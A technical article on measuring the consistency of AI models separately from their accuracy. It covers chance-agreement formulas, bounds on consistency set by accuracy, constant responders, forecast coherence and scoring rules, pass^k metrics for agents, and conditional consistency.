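# Separating consistency from accuracy when measuring the coherence of AI models

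## How accuracy alone raises a consistency score

Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers fit with one another, and accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Researchers measure both mainly on language models. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, but most consistency scores only compare the model's answers with each other, which makes them attractive when nobody yet knows the right answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidency, a mistake anyone can see before the vote.

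A model that answers every question correctly also gives the same answer when a question is reworded, so its high consistency score partly reflects its accuracy. A model can also be perfectly consistent by giving one fixed answer to everything, even if that answer is wrong.

### Three meanings of the word

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2019 to 2025 and finds no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some of the definitions in use contradict each other, but most of the measurements relevant here fall into one of three categories.

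To test whether a model gives the same answer again, researchers reword or translate the question, or repeat it verbatim, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, give the example of a factual question whose correct answer is Rabat. The model answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German, so it is consistent but wrong both times.

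A bundle is a group of related questions, such as an original and its edited version, that researchers score together. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, define consistency as the share of bundles in which every answer is correct. One of their bundles asks which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and then which has fewer. The model has to answer Marsilea to one question and Brabejum to the other. This version, called bundle consistency, requires an answer key because it includes correctness in its definition.

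Some consistency tests check whether a model's answers obey a rule from logic or probability theory. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019), an early paper on logical constraints, uses the rule that if sentence P entails sentence H, and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. A model that accepts the two premises and denies the conclusion is inconsistent, whatever the true relations between the three sentences. For probabilities, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares a model's probability that someone in cryopreservation will be revived before 2200 with its probability that nobody will. The two should add up to 1, and the violation is the distance of their sum from 1, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 give a violation of 0.2.

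A model's raw consistency is the share of related questions or repeated runs on which its answers agree, or on which the rule holds, with no adjustment for accuracy.

### Agreement between unrelated answers

To calculate how much raw consistency accuracy produces by itself, suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test with K options per question, and reaches the same accuracy on a reworded version. Assume that the two sets of answers are otherwise independent, so a correct answer to one wording doesn't make a correct answer to the other more likely. Assume also that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options.

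Both answers to a question are then correct with probability *a* × *a*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)², and in that case the second wrong answer matches the first one time in K − 1. The two ways of agreeing add up to

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)² / (K − 1)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression, with a separate term for each model, to calculate how often two unrelated language models would agree. It replaces accuracy with the average probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which approaches accuracy if the model's confidence is well calibrated. The arithmetic is the same for two sets of answers from a single model.

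| Accuracy | Agreement, K = 2 | Agreement, K = 4 | Agreement, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agreement is lowest, at 1/K, when accuracy is also 1/K, which is no better than guessing. As accuracy rises from there to 1, agreement also rises to 1. On a four-option test, raising accuracy from 50% to 90% raises agreement from 33% to 81%, even though the two answers to each question are assumed to be independent. When accuracy is near 100%, each further point adds about two points of agreement, and the number of options hardly matters because nearly all the agreement is on the correct answer.

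Raw consistency scores can mislead anyone who compares two models. Suppose that on a four-option test one model has an accuracy of 90% and a raw consistency of 85%, while another has 60% and 65%. Accuracy alone would give the first model a consistency of 81%, so its answers are only about 4 points more consistent than unrelated answers would be. Accuracy alone would give the second model 41%, and its answers exceed that by 24 points.

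The independence assumption is plainly false for a model that answers the same question twice, but it gives a baseline, which is the agreement to expect if the two answers shared nothing except the model's general level of skill. The assumption that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options can be tested. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more 36 of them did. In all but one of these seven cases the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct, so the most extreme examples are better evidence of faults in the test than of how the models make errors. They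 also involve agreement between different models, while the question here is whether one model agrees with itself across two wordings.

Still, some wrong options are more tempting than others, which can matter a good deal for weak models but very little for strong ones. If all the errors on each question went to the same wrong option, a four-option test would behave like a two-option test. The table shows that agreement would then rise from 0.33 to 0.50 at 50% accuracy, but only from 0.81 to 0.82 at 90%.

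Many studies record only whether each answer was right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Two unrelated sets of answers with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ then agree at the rate *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). When the accuracies are equal, this is the K = 2 column of the table. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used this formula in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image-recognition systems with human observers, and Athreya and Malladi (2026) applied it to a test of 45 vision models in *More Accurate, Less Human*. Unrelated observers agree 90.5% of the time if both are 95% accurate, and 60% of the time if both are 71.9% accurate, the average for the ten people in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette-recognition task. "Overlap therefore mostly restates accuracy," they write. Both groups subtract the chance agreement and rescale the remainder, which gives a statistic called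 kappa.

### The limits that accuracy sets

The formulas so far depend on independence. Some limits on agreement hold without it, whatever the relation between the two sets of answers.

Let *x* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly both times. Then *a*₁ − *x* is the share it gets right only the first time, *a*₂ − *x* the share it gets right only the second time, and 1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂ + *x* the share it gets wrong twice. Agreement in correctness is the share right twice plus the share wrong twice:

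agreement in correctness = 1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂ + 2*x*

The limits on agreement follow from how large or small *x* can be. Since *x* cannot exceed the smaller of the two accuracies, agreement is at most 1 − |*a*₁ − *a*₂|. The smallest possible *x* is 0, unless the two accuracies add up to more than 1, in which case the correct answers must overlap by at least *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. Agreement is therefore at least |*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1|. Geirhos and colleagues state the same two limits.

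| Accuracies | Lowest possible | If unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A model that is 50% accurate on both tests can get any consistency score, but one that is 99% accurate on both must score between 98% and 100%. It scores 98% if its errors on the two tests never overlap. When the two accuracies add up to at least 1, the width of the range of possible scores is twice the error rate of the more accurate set of answers, so the range shrinks toward zero as both accuracies approach 1.

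The upper limit also holds when researchers compare the answers themselves. The row with 80% and 60% is an example from Ohmer and colleagues. Agreement is highest, at 80%, when the same 60% of questions are right both times and the same 20% are wrong both times. They applied the limit to GPT-3.5, a language model from 2023, after asking it to paraphrase or translate the test questions itself. They left out two of the simple factual tasks because accuracy was at or near its maximum for at least one wording, and when one set of answers is entirely correct, consistency equals the accuracy of the other set.

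On the tasks that remained, the model was much less consistent than its accuracy allowed. On questions about who had won medals in Olympic downhill skiing, its accuracy was below 38% for every version of the question. It gave the same answer to an English paraphrase 61.5% of the time, against 88.9% when the original question was repeated. Asked for the women's bronze medallist of 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli in reply to the original and Karin Dedler in reply to the paraphrase. Because repeating the question changed far fewer answers than paraphrasing it, randomness in the model's output cannot be the main cause of the inconsistency.

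GPT-3.5 was also more consistent on the tasks it solved well, but Ohmer and colleagues interpret this cautiously. A model could learn the right answer to each wording separately, without connecting the wordings, and its consistency would still go up.

Accuracy also limits bundle consistency, which for pairs of questions is the share of pairs with both answers correct. With *n* pairs and *A* correct answers out of 2*n*, Johnson and Marasović show that the number of fully correct pairs is at most *A*/2, rounded down. The minimum is *A* − *n*, or zero if *A* is smaller than *n*. On a test of 100 pairs, a model with 130 correct answers can have anywhere from 30 to 65 fully correct pairs. With 180 correct answers the range is 80 to 90, and with 196 it is 96 to 98. Bundle consistency can never exceed accuracy, and the range of possible scores narrows as accuracy approaches 100%.

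A stable accuracy score does not imply stable answers. When a model is equally accurate on two wordings of the same questions, its consistency can be as high as 100%, but it need not be. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet the systems changed their answers to between 8% and 23% of the items. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, while the share of questions on which a model switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%. Average accuracy changes little in such cases because gains and losses on individual questions largely cancel out.

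### The constant responder

A constant responder is a model that gives the same answer, or nearly the same score, whatever the question. It distorts consistency scores in the opposite way, because its answers agree perfectly even if they are inaccurate.

*Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2021) tested language models, which were much weaker then, on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), where a model has to decide whether two sentences are equivalent in meaning. The paper altered the sentence pairs in two ways without changing their meaning, by swapping the order of the sentences while keeping the label on each, and by replacing the colon after each label with brackets. ELECTRA-small classified every pair as "equivalent", so it scored 100% for consistency under both changes. ELECTRA-large was far more accurate, at 87.7%, but its consistency scores were lower,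 at 92.6% and 96.4%.

Jang and colleagues warn against trusting high consistency when accuracy is very low. But ELECTRA-small's accuracy was not low enough to make a reader suspicious. The model answered "equivalent" every time and was right 68.4% of the time, because that was the share of pairs whose correct label was "equivalent". The five human annotators, each working on a sample of 30 items, averaged only 59.3%. A reader would have to know how often each label occurs, or look at the answers, to notice that the model always gave the same one.

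Newer models can behave similarly. Athreya and Malladi showed vision models three numbered items and asked which was the odd one out. Several small open models nearly always gave the same number. They scored 35% and 39% on the two versions of the task, slightly above the 33% expected from random guessing, because the correct answers were spread slightly unevenly over the three positions.

Logical and probabilistic checks have the same weakness. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every question passes every negation check, because its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1. It satisfies seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use, including those for paraphrases and for one event that implies another. It fails the other three. One of these requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the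 forecaster answers 0.5. Despite passing most of the checks, the forecaster has a Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened) of 0.25, which Paleka and colleagues treat as the level of random guessing.

Bundles offer some protection, depending on how researchers build them. A model that always answers "Marsilea" gets only one question in the plant bundle right, so it fails the bundle. If a bundle instead consists of paraphrases with a single correct answer, the same model passes whenever its fixed answer is right, so its bundle consistency equals its accuracy.

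A model can also be consistently wrong by making a different mistake on each question and repeating it whenever that question is asked. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) put clinical questions to several small models in different prompt styles. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on every dataset, between 0.845 and 0.888, and the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5%. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.774 to 0.807, and the most accurate on most of the datasets. The limits above tie consistency more closely to accuracy as accuracy rises, so the paper's conclusion that the two are independent dimensions is too strong as a general statement. At the accuracies in this study, the limits still allow consistency to vary widely between models.

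Both distortions may have affected the results of *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which compared accuracy with the share of answers that stayed the same across paraphrases. The correlation was 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones. The paper interprets the positive correlation as a sign that larger models cope better with changes of wording. This may be right, but the agreement formula predicts a positive correlation even if they do not. The formula cannot produce a negative correlation among models that do better than guessing, so it is more likely that the smaller models' result came from repeating the same wrong answers across paraphrases.

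A raw consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. Suppose that a model switches between right and wrong on 23% of questions when the wording changes. If its accuracy is 70%, it would switch on 42% of questions if its answers to the two wordings were independent, so it is much more consistent than its accuracy alone would make it. If its accuracy is 87%, independent answers would also switch on about 23% of questions, so the score is no evidence of consistency beyond what accuracy produces. A measure of consistency therefore needs to isolate the part of the score that accuracy doesn't explain.

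## The case for raw consistency scores reported beside accuracy

The simplest way to handle the overlap between consistency and accuracy is to report raw consistency, with accuracy beside it where an answer key exists, and adjust neither. Any correction for accuracy needs an accuracy figure, so nobody can apply one to forecasts about 2028 or to single moves by a chess engine that plays better than any human. The overlap is also the reason to test consistency in these cases, because a score unrelated to accuracy would not indicate whether the answers are right.

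### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr make this argument in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Each of their checks uses questions that a person can verify are related in a way that constrains the correct answers, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, to be consistent, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A model that breaks such a rule has made at least one mistake, although the check doesn't show which answer is wrong.

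A raw score can therefore set an upper limit on accuracy without an answer key. Suppose a model answers each question in two wordings that have the same correct answer, and its two answers differ on a fraction *d* of the questions. At least one answer is wrong each time they differ, so at least *d*/2 of all the answers are wrong, and average accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *d*/2. This limit can be loose: for GPT-3.5 on the Olympic skiing questions, it is 81%, more than twice the model's real accuracy. But subtracting chance agreement from the score would lose even this loose limit.

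Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and the transformed board differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, playing the move that Leela recommended lowered its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions made these failures 3 to 6.6 times rarer, so consistency rose with playing strength. The relation was weaker between engines of different design, where the stronger engine by the usual measures was not necessarily the more consistent one.

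The other argument for raw scores is that contradictions harm people whatever causes them, and raw scores count contradictions directly. The same researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases it denied bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. Those suspects would be harmed even if a model of that accuracy can be expected to contradict itself about that often. Faghih and colleagues add that people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect and how well they know the language, so a model whose answers depend on wording serves some users worse than others.

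Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. GPT-3.5-turbo gave contradictory answers far less often on bail decisions than on forecasts. Fluri and colleagues suspect this is because the bail data had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule every time, but that rule may still be legally wrong. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same answer to every question passes many checks even though its answers carry no information.

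### Avoidable error in incoherent probabilities

When the answers are probabilities, consistency and accuracy are mathematically linked. Forecasts for a group of related events are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with the first work on how coherence relates to error. He measured error as the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

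Predd and colleagues prove that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total error, whichever events occur. No other set of forecasts can beat a coherent set in this way. The result holds for squared error and every other proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that forecasters expect to minimise by stating the probability they really believe.

A model might give event A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0.5, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Subtracting half the excess from each gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4.

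| Forecasts for A and not-A | Squared error if A happens | Squared error if A doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The error falls by exactly 0.02 whichever outcome occurs. On a graph with one forecast on each axis, the coherent pairs form the line where the two forecasts add up to 1, and both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie on it. The correction moves the original pair to the nearest point on this line, meeting the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the original pair to either outcome is the squared distance to the line plus the squared distance along the line to that outcome. The correction removes only the first part, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

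In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + *d*, the avoidable error is *d*²/2. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, derive the same expression up to a constant factor. They also state the general result that moving to the nearest coherent forecast reduces the error by at least the distance from coherence. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns event E a probability of 0.95 and event F a probability of 0.55, although F happens whenever E does. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both. It reduces the error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only F happens.

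The avoidable part of the error is often small. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, the sum of the forecasts for an event and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4. The formula implies an avoidable squared error of at least 0.029 per forecast for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.0025 for GPT-4, whereas a forecaster who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25. Making forecasts coherent removes only the avoidable part. For example, the corrected forecasts above still have an error of 0.72 if A doesn't happen.

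The guarantee also covers only the total error. If A happens, the correction raises the error of the forecast for A from 0.09 to 0.16 and lowers the error of the forecast for "not A" by a larger amount. Someone who only wanted to know about A would have been better off with the incoherent forecast.

### Consistency as a stand-in for forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues measured how strongly consistency and accuracy correlate in practice. Their arbitrage metric treats a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *q* receives log *q* − log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) − log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. With prices of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for "not A", the trader does best by moving them to about 0.604 and 0.396, which earns 0.043 whether or not A happens.

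That profit is also the amount by which the correction lowers the model's logarithmic penalty, so the arbitrage metric also measures avoidable error, but with a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* treats sure losses in betting as the other classic argument for coherence, and *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that the betting and squared-penalty definitions classify the same forecasts as coherent.

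Because the arbitrage metric uses logarithms, it penalizes errors near certainty more heavily. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, but the metric is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the metric reaches 0.01. Their second measure, the frequentist metric, is based on a hypothetical forecaster who estimates every probability by simulating the world many times and counting how often the event occurs. It expresses the model's violation in standard deviations of that forecaster's sampling error.

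They tested forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 written from news articles. They then correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Website questions: arbitrage | Website questions: frequentist | News questions: arbitrage | News questions: frequentist |
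|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| A and B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| A or B | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |

Only four of the ten checks had correlations above 0.30 on the news questions. Three of those four are the checks that a forecaster fails by always answering 50%. With so few forecasters this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that a check is a better sign of accuracy when forecasters cannot pass it by giving vague answers.

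Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they report the correlation between the Brier score and a model's error rate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, which was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier score. For someone who only wants to predict which forecaster will be accurate, it doesn't matter that general ability contributes to both consistency and accuracy.

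Reporting both scores matters to anyone who hopes to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions and replacing its forecast with the corrected one. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. One reason may be that the theorem guarantees a gain only over the whole group of related questions, not on the original question.

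The method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cut the squared error on negation checks by 88% to 91%. It also lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to between 0.137 and 0.139 on the original questions, and by 20% on their negated versions. These figures show that consistency and accuracy can improve together, but not how much of the gain in accuracy came from coherence.

The choice of checks strongly affects the score. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two checks that compare the probabilities of different outcomes of one event. A check that nearly every model passes can't be used to rank them. But o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the negation checks set by Paleka and colleagues, who put each question to the model separately. The method is motivated by long-range forecasts, and Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000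 groups of questions about events up to 2028. Consistency will be the only score available on these questions for some time.

### Scores that merge the two properties

Where an answer key exists, some researchers combine accuracy and consistency in one number. A common choice for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, is pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) traces it to τ-bench, a 2024 test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but on only 25% when all eight attempts had to succeed. With *c* successes in *n* runs of a task, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimate as

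pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of four has a pass^2 of 3/6, or 0.5, on that task. Averaging over tasks gives the overall score.

A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs it to be right every time, and neither accuracy nor agreement alone measures this. Pass^20 counts only the tasks an agent solves in all 20 attempts, so repeating a wrong answer doesn't raise the score. It can also reveal differences between agents that don't show up in single runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fifth on single attempts, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% in all 20 attempts.

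Accuracy still limits the score. If an agent succeeds on a share *a* of single attempts, its pass^k is at most *a*, which it reaches when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. Pass^k falls to *a* to the power *k* when every task is equally hard and the runs are independent, the reference case in *ReliabilityBench* (2026). With GPT-4o's 61% success rate and eight attempts, pass^k can range from 2% to 61%.

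Because of this range, very different agents can share a score. An accurate but unreliable agent that succeeds on every task with probability 0.9 has a pass^8 of 0.43. So does a perfectly consistent agent that always solves the same 43% of the tasks and always fails the rest. If an update lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.35, the developer could not tell from the score whether the agent had lost skill or become less consistent.

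The problem is worst at the lowest scores. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, reports a pass^3 of zero for 11 of 13 agents on one group of tasks. A zero can come from an agent that succeeds now and then or from one that never does. GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at every task in a set of 18, which counts as perfect consistency if one records only whether each attempt was right or wrong.

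*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports single-run success as capability and success in every run (pass^k) as reliability. It adds a paired test of which tasks an agent gained or lost between two settings, because pass^k only summarises performance across tasks.

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, propose a larger set of merged scores for multiple-choice tests. They gave eight models the questions from four tests, with the answer options in ten different orders. Their measure of "response consistency" is the share of orders in which a model answers a question correctly, so a model that picks the same wrong option all ten times scores zero. Minimum-consistency accuracy at a threshold *c* is the share of questions on which response consistency is at least *c*. At a threshold of 1.0, a question counts only if the model gets it right in every order, so the score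 is a form of bundle consistency.

Plotting this accuracy against the threshold gives a falling curve. The CORE index multiplies the area under the curve by the curve's similarity to the flat line that a perfect model would produce. Cavalin and colleagues measure this similarity with dynamic time warping, a technique for comparing the shapes of curves.

Their definitions imply that both quantities are close to plain accuracy. A question that the model gets right in seven orders out of ten counts at every threshold up to 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 to the area. The area over all questions is therefore the average accuracy across the ten orders. The similarity is the same number, because warping cannot bring a curve any closer to a flat line. This makes CORE roughly the square of average accuracy, plus a small amount from using only eleven thresholds. The published figures for two of the tests,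 MMLU-Redux and TruthfulQA, match this calculation to within 0.004. The figures for MedQA and for several models on ARC-Challenge do not, and the definitions don't explain the difference.

One model might be right in all ten orders on half the questions and in none on the other half, while another is right in five of the ten orders on every question. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but their minimum-consistency accuracy at 1.0 is 50% and zero respectively, a difference a consistency measure should detect. By the published definitions, their CORE scores are 0.26 and 0.28, so the less consistent model scores slightly higher.

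Cavalin and colleagues also simulated models that guess among two, five or ten options, then raised the probability of the correct option in steps of 0.1 until the answers were always right. Each simulated answer is drawn independently, so the curves show how much consistency to expect from accuracy alone under that assumption. At 64.3% accuracy, the average of Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B on MMLU-Redux, a simulated model would get only about 1% of the questions right in all ten orders, while the real model got 43.5%. Readers cannot make this comparison from the charts of the real models, however, because the reference curve there is for a pure guesser, which is much less accurate than most of the models.

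### Several scores side by side

Reporting separate numbers avoids the ambiguity of a merged score. Faghih and colleagues published an extensive set of such numbers in July 2026. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to confirm that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with these judgements in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers compared a model's accuracy on the original wording with the accuracy of its majority answer across all wordings. They also reported how often the original answer differed from the majority (the mismatch rate) and how often a question received more than one kind of answer.

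| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority answer | Mismatch rate | Questions with mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, SimpleQA | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

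GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions. For all 13 models on all four tests, average accuracy across the wordings was within 7.3 points of accuracy on the original wording.

The SimpleQA results show why consistency and accuracy should be reported together. Judged only by mixed answers, Llama-3.1 8B was seven times as consistent as GPT-4.1, but its accuracy was 0.9%. On a subset of the questions, it declined to answer 95.3% of the time. It is a constant responder that defaults to declining, and the accuracy column is enough to reveal the problem.

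Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in every wording. They call the difference the reliability gap. In some cases a model answered about 30% more questions correctly in at least one wording than in the original wording. They take this as evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't always retrieve. Each additional paraphrase can only raise the first share and lower the second, so gaps from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of wordings.

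Faulty paraphrases may account for much of the small amount of inconsistency that strong models show. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to confirm each GSM8K paraphrase, GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7%. Their conclusion that the results survive stricter filtering holds for the overall pattern.

Even when consistency and accuracy are reported in separate columns, the reader must work out how much consistency the accuracy already implies. Faghih and colleagues find that the reliability gap is widest for models of middling accuracy and narrower for strong ones, and suggest that strong models retrieve their knowledge more dependably. Accuracy alone would produce the same pattern, even if retrieval were no more dependable, because unrelated answers differ in correctness most often at 50% accuracy and never at 100%.

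On GSM8K the mismatch rate of Qwen-3 0.6B is almost six times that of GPT-4.1. Given the accuracies in the table, if the original and majority answers were unrelated, they would mismatch on 47% of questions for Qwen-3 0.6B and 12% for GPT-4.1. The observed rates are 37% and 27% of those figures, so adjusting for accuracy removes most of the sixfold difference. A user choosing between the two models should still go by the sixfold difference, because it reflects how often each model will change its answer. But it would mislead a researcher asking whether GPT-4.1 is better at recognising two wordings as the same question.

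## Conditioning on whether the answers are right or wrong

A raw consistency score combines questions the model first answered correctly with questions it first got wrong. Suppose two models each repeat 95% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones when the wording changes. If one is 90% accurate and the other 60%, their raw scores are 89.5% and 73%, even though they are equally consistent within each group. Some researchers therefore report conditional consistency, computed only within a chosen group.

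### Four ways to choose the group

One option is to take the questions where the model's first answer is correct and count how often its second answer agrees. Another is to take the questions where the first answer is wrong and count how often the model repeats it. A narrower option is to take only the questions the model gets wrong both times and count how often the two wrong answers match.

For logical rules, the group consists of the cases where the model accepts the rule's premises, and the score is how often it also accepts the conclusion. This version needs no answer key, because it depends only on what the model accepts.

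The table gives the values the first three scores would have on a four-option test if the answers to two wordings were unrelated and errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. These are the same assumptions as in the agreement formula.

| Accuracy | First answer correct | First answer wrong | Both answers wrong | Questions missed twice, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 250 |
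| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 2.5 |

Only the score for questions a model gets wrong both times is unaffected by accuracy, because two unrelated errors match one time in three no matter how many errors the model makes. Researchers can therefore compare weak and strong models against the same baseline, which they can't do with a raw score.

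The 1/3 figure assumes that errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options. If the options receive shares *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ of the errors, two unrelated errors both fall on the first with probability *q*₁², so they match on any of the three with probability *q*₁² + *q*₂² + *q*₃². When one option receives 80% of the errors and the others 10% each, this is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.66. A model whose wrong answers matched 60% of the time would seem almost twice as consistent as chance if compared with 1/3, but its errors would match less often than unrelated errors with this uneven distribution.

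### Repeated errors as evidence of a shared understanding

Ohmer and colleagues argue that matching wrong answers are better evidence of real consistency than matching right answers. GPT-3.5 could have learned a right answer separately in each language, but it is much less likely to have learned the same mistake twice. A shared mistake therefore more strongly suggests that both answers come from one underlying representation, even though that representation is wrong.

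They tested this in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and with English paraphrases. The tasks were simple factual questions and four standard language tests on recognising paraphrases, judging whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the more plausible cause or effect, and reading comprehension. In every task, the model was more consistent on questions where it had answered the English original correctly. The gap was larger across languages and paraphrases than when they repeated the same English question, so randomness in the output can't fully explain the gap. They conclude that the model worked out many of its answers separately for each version.

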